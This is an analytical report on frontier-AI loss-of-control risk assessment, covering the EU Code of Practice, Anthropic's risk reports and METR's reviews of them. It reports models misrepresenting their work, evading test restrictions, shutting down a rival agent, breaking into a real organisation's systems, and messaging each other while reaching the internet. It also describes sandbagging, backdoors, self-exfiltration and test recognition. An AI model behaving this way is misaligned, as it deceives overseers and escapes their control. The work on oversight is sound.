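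| Write scenarios (2.2) | Develop scenarios for every risk identified | How many, how detailed and about what |
| Gather evidence and test (3.1, 3.2) | Collect information from outside the model and run rigorous tests | Which sources and tests |
| Model and estimate (3.3, 3.4) | Build on the scenarios and estimate probability and severity | The method, and whether to use numbers or words |
| Monitor after release (3.5) | Keep gathering evidence and give outside evaluators free access | How to monitor, and how to select evaluators |
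| Accept or reject the risk (4.1, 4.2) | Set measurable tiers with a safety margin, and proceed only if the risk is acceptable | How much risk is acceptable |

The Code's appendix, as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it, describes loss of control as the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It lists possible causes: misalignment, deception, self-replication, resistance to having its goals changed, power-seeking, and a model building or improving AI systems by itself. These all concern the model, so a provider that worked only from this description could easily write all its scenarios about hostile models. Periods when engineers are away, such as weekends, are covered only indirectly, because a separate list of risk sources includes the level of human oversight. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, stresses that providers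 have to examine such sources as well as capabilities.

Measure 2.2 of the Code is one sentence long and calls for "appropriate" scenarios, which the glossary defines only as scenarios in which a systemic risk might materialise. The Code doesn't specify whether providers should collect published scenarios, combine lists of actors and targets, or start from what the system can reach, although that choice largely determines what they find. METR has published a template with sample scenarios and risk tiers for companies to adapt. This should help smaller providers, but if many of them copy it, their scenarios will share its omissions.

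The rules for evidence are much more specific. Providers may draw on incident records, forecasts and expert interviews, and their tests must include open-ended exploration as well as fixed tasks. Test results must reliably indicate how the model behaves outside the test, which providers can show, for example, by documenting how the test environment differs from real use. Providers must also minimise the chance that a model hides its abilities from them. Under the Code, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most tests. Qualified outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to one already judged safe or the provider has searched early and found nobody suitable.

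The Code accepts an estimate in the form of a probability distribution, a range of percentages paired with a range of damages in euros, or a single word such as "moderate". It therefore does not settle the dispute between SaferAI and Carlucci and colleagues over putting numbers on loss of control. Both could claim to be using the "state-of-the-art" methods that the Code requires.

The Code requires providers to define risk tiers for loss of control by what models can do, though they may add propensities and risk estimates. At least one tier must lie beyond the current model, and providers must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. Capabilities are easier to measure than propensities, but tiers based on them would be a poor guide to accidents like the weekend leak, which needed very little capability. The Code sets no quantitative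 threshold of its own, unlike the aviation rule that Murray and colleagues cite.

After release, a provider has five days to make a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, and two days if the model has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. Both periods start when the provider learns of the model's involvement. A company that took eight days to notice an attack by its own agents, as OpenAI did in July, would therefore have until the thirteenth day to report it.

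### What is binding

Signing the Code is voluntary, and providers that don't sign can show in other ways that they meet the Act's requirements, which are binding. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), these requirements have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to request information, obtain access to models and have models recalled.

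Under the Code, adherence is not conclusive evidence that a provider has complied with the law, so the Commission could ask a signatory why it had written no scenario about unsupervised agents. The Commission would find it harder to prove that the omission broke the law, because the word "appropriate" leaves room for disagreement.

California's Senate Bill 53 is also binding, and Stix and colleagues list it with the EU Code among recent legal frameworks that address loss of control. The California law requires developers to assess catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, prepare quarterly summaries and report safety incidents. The EU Code also covers internal use, but a full assessment need not be complete until a model goes on the market. Before that, lighter tests at chosen points may be enough. A developer can have a model for months before releasing it. Anthropic's chief executive,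 Dario Amodei, wrote in a reply to a critic that the company first had Mythos-class models in February 2026 and made them generally available in June. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces the reply in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026).

The critic, Nathan Calvin, had complained that Anthropic's "frontier compliance framework", which supplements its own safety policy, contains nothing binding on internal deployment. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei defended the framework as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility is useful when models change every few months, but it also lets the company decide how strictly to treat models that nobody outside can yet examine.

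### Anthropic's pathways to harm

Anthropic has published a series of risk reports that show what such an assessment can look like. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) examined the models the company had deployed by summer 2025. They wrote it as practice for possible future duties under the company's own safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The report covered autonomous actions by a misaligned model that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe, a narrower subject than loss of control in general. It rated the risk "very low, but not fully negligible".

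The pilot considered nine pathways. In February 2026, Anthropic published a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. The news site SOFX lists its eight pathways. In four, the model corrupts its developer's work. It could do safety research slightly badly across many tasks (diffuse sandbagging), sabotage a critical piece of code, plant a hidden way in for a later model, or poison training data. In two others, it escapes supervision by copying itself to outside servers or continuing to run inside the company without permission. It could also sabotage work at other AI developers or manipulate government decisions. None of the eight covers an honest mistake by an unmonitored agent.

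Much of the evidence applied to all the pathways. According to SOFX, Anthropic relied heavily on the similarity between Opus 4.6 and earlier models that many people had used without signs of deliberate misbehaviour. The company's broader *Risk Report* of February 2026 adds arguments about what training rewards and how hard it is to produce a coherently or subtly misaligned model. Because these arguments count against every pathway, an error in them would mean that all the pathways are more likely than they seemed.

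In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) assessed Claude Mythos Preview using a wider range of evidence. It covered checks on the training process and three abilities that a saboteur would need: reasoning without leaving a readable trace, keeping secrets, and acting carefully and decisively. Three days later, Anthropic openly revised the document to clarify that the staff who tried to defeat its monitoring had attacked one key component, not the whole system. The correction was small, but it narrows what the test can support, because a result for one component is little evidence about the others.

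### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's second periodic *Risk Report*, published on 14 August 2026, covers February to July. Its assessment of misalignment concentrates on Mythos 5 and an unreleased system it calls Model 2, and rests on eight claims. The first is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Others distinguish known misalignment from undiscovered misalignment, which may be context-dependent, appearing only in some circumstances, or pervasive, affecting the model's behaviour generally. The report then judges whether safeguards would prevent a catastrophe in each case.

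| Type of misalignment | Route to catastrophe | Would safeguards prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Known or context-dependent | Reversible threats from use inside the company | Likely |
| Known or context-dependent | Diffuse sandbagging | Likely |
| Known or context-dependent | Irreversible threats from use inside the company | Likely |
| Known or context-dependent | Use by customers | Somewhat likely, and the threat is less likely to begin with |
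| Unknown and pervasive | All routes | Somewhat likely |

The judgement about unknown, pervasive misalignment matters most because Anthropic expects its safeguards to help least in this case. The report calls such misalignment "very unlikely", based on four arguments. Experience with earlier models and the results of alignment tests each support a rating of "unlikely". Experiments in which researchers deliberately design training to produce bad behaviour, and a review of how the company trained these models, each support a rating of "somewhat unlikely".

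Four moderate arguments can add up to a strong one, but only if each supplies information that the others don't. Suppose a reader starts with a 20% chance that a new model has a hidden problem of this kind, and assumes that a sound model always passes the alignment tests while a misaligned one passes half the time. After a pass, the chance falls to 11%. If the misaligned model can recognise the tests and passes nine times in ten, the chance falls only to 18%. Experience with earlier models is open to the same doubt, since tests may have wrongly cleared those models too. One of the four main limitations Anthropic lists in the report is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

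Anthropic raised its overall risk rating for misalignment from "very low" in February to "low" in August, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* (2026) attributes the change to behaviour in tests designed to bring out dangerous tendencies. Mythos 5 misrepresented the quality of its work, tried to get round restrictions in a test environment and shut down a rival when several agents competed for resources. Results from cybersecurity tests also contributed, although Anthropic withheld some details.

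The rating can move against the company's interest, which is a good sign, but the February rating rested on an incomplete record. In January, an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into a real organisation's systems during a misconfigured test, and Anthropic did not find out until August. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that a first search of about 141,000 transcripts missed the case, which staff found while assembling material for METR. One incident in a test might not have changed the February rating, but it shows that a finding of "no signs of trouble" depends partly on how thoroughly a company has looked.

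### Safety cases and risk models

Anthropic's eight claims look more like a safety case than a risk model. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Someone writing a safety case starts with that conclusion and has to defend it, whereas a risk modeler starts with the ways things could go wrong and may reach any conclusion.

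For the billing agent, a risk model would list the ways customer records might leak and estimate how likely each is. A safety case might claim that the agent cannot publish customer records this weekend. The company would support the claim by showing that the cloud account doesn't allow public folders, that an engineer has tested the restriction, and that the agent has no other way to send data out. It would not have to estimate how often the agent would try. A sceptical reviewer could then challenge one step, for instance by pointing out that the agent can send email.

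Most safety cases still need a risk model, because the developer has to show that its list of dangers is complete enough. In the August report, the seventh claim is that the threat modelling is "sufficient". Every other claim depends on this one, because strong evidence about the pathways the company considered won't make up for one it missed.

The form is also more prone to bias than risk models are, because people who set out to defend a conclusion tend to look for evidence in its favour, particularly when their employer wants to release the product. The EU Code partly addresses this by asking for both documents. Providers have to model and estimate the risk, then justify accepting it and state the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

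In September 2026, OpenAI proposed that safety cases should precede frontier training runs. The timing matters because its own agents had been leaving each other messages and reaching the internet during training in May, long before any release. An assessment required only before release would come too late to address such behavior. But developers can't test a model before it exists, so a safety case written before training would have to rely on earlier models, forecasts of the new model's abilities, and limits on what it can reach while it learns. It would therefore be strongest on the setting and weakest on propensity. It would also need updating during the run, because a model may acquire an ability partway through that its developers had earlier ruled out.

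### Who can check the developers

In all of these documents, the developer chooses the scenarios, holds the data, sets the thresholds and decides what the public may read. Anthropic changed its threshold for automated AI research between its February and August reports. It may have had good reasons, since old thresholds go out of date, but readers can no longer judge the company against the same threshold in both reports. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), sees the whole policy as a plan that Anthropic can rewrite at any time and that therefore depends on trust.

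Verbal ratings make it harder to test whether a risk report can be trusted. Suppose one reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 5% and thinks safeguards that are "somewhat likely" to work would fail 45% of the time. Another reads the same words as 0.1% and 25%. Multiplying the two figures gives the first reader a 2.3% chance of catastrophe and the second 0.025%, which is 90 times lower. Both readings fit the wording, and a year without a catastrophe would not show which was right.

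Anthropic's emphasis also differs between documents. In its August report, the company judges that safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe from diffuse sandbagging. In documents filed in October for its planned share offering, it warns that its monitoring does not cover every deployment and may miss subtle or diffuse misbehaviour, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* (2026). Investors therefore got a plainer warning about this pathway than the report's word "likely" suggests, though the two statements can both be true and companies selling shares have reason to list every danger they can think of.

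The developers' best reply is that nobody else knows enough to do the work. After finding the January incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. One person reading those at a minute each would need about 77 working years. An outsider without access to the logs, the staff and the unreleased models could not begin such a review. Outsiders would also struggle to find out which permissions agents have inside the company. The hazard analysis of AI developers had this problem because it had to rely on public documents.

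This strongly supports having developers write the reports, but gives little support for treating their conclusions as final. The January case came to light only because Anthropic was preparing material for someone else. Anthropic also used Claude to search for misconduct by Claude and included Claude's own review in the August report. Claude could miss problems in both that a different reviewer might catch.

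METR has reviewed the series from the start. Reviewing the pilot, METR (2025) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low, though one disagreement slightly reduced its confidence. METR (2026) reached the same view as Anthropic on Opus 4.6 but called several supporting claims weak without further analysis. It added that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. METR could not have known about the January break-in, which happened in a test. Its statement about public use was therefore accurate, but the record behind it was less reassuring than it looked.

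METR was more critical of the February report's section on automated research, which matters for oversight because faster research leaves people less time to examine each model. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. The claim could still be right, but a regulator that has to rely on the report's argument can't tell whether it is.

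The terms of these reviews have varied. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal version of the August report. In Mowshowitz's summary, the reviewers doubted the method but agreed that the risk is low. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. By contrast, the EU Code normally lets a provider delay findings from outside evaluators of a released model by at most 30 working days, although that rule was not written for reviews of a company's own report.

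For the August section on automated research, METR had much better access. Anthropic had kept its rating at "low" but, according to ai.rud.is, with less confidence, because its models had outgrown its best task-based tests. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This is the most useful disagreement in the series because it concerns a threshold Anthropic set itself rather than the meaning of a word like "low".

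However, readers can't fully check it. METR published a longer study of the speed of research at Anthropic alongside the review, and Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR's statement that Anthropic redacted some of the findings that most influenced its conclusions about risk. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to speed up too, which would increase the danger. That is a reasonable ground for withholding them from the public, but a much weaker one for withholding them from a regulator bound to confidentiality. The EU Code already gives the Commission's AI Office access to unredacted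 safety frameworks.

An outside body can also put the same questions to several companies, so that none of them chooses its own scenario. METR did this with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. According to URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), METR concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small unauthorised deployment but could not have made it very robust. The exercise left out indirect ways of undermining human control, so independently chosen scenarios can have gaps too.

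Outside review may achieve little if the company doesn't want to hear the findings. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, resigned in 2026. In an essay that Mowshowitz quotes in *The Safety Culture at the Labs Is Broken* (2026), Robinson argued that new rules and laws would not be enough unless the companies' culture changed.

Developers could make their ratings easier to test without revealing secrets by extending the EU Code's requirement to state when a justification would fail. Each report could name events that would raise the rating, such as an agent breaking into a real company's systems and going unnoticed for more than a month. If Anthropic had included that condition in February, the January break-in would have met it as soon as staff found the transcripts.
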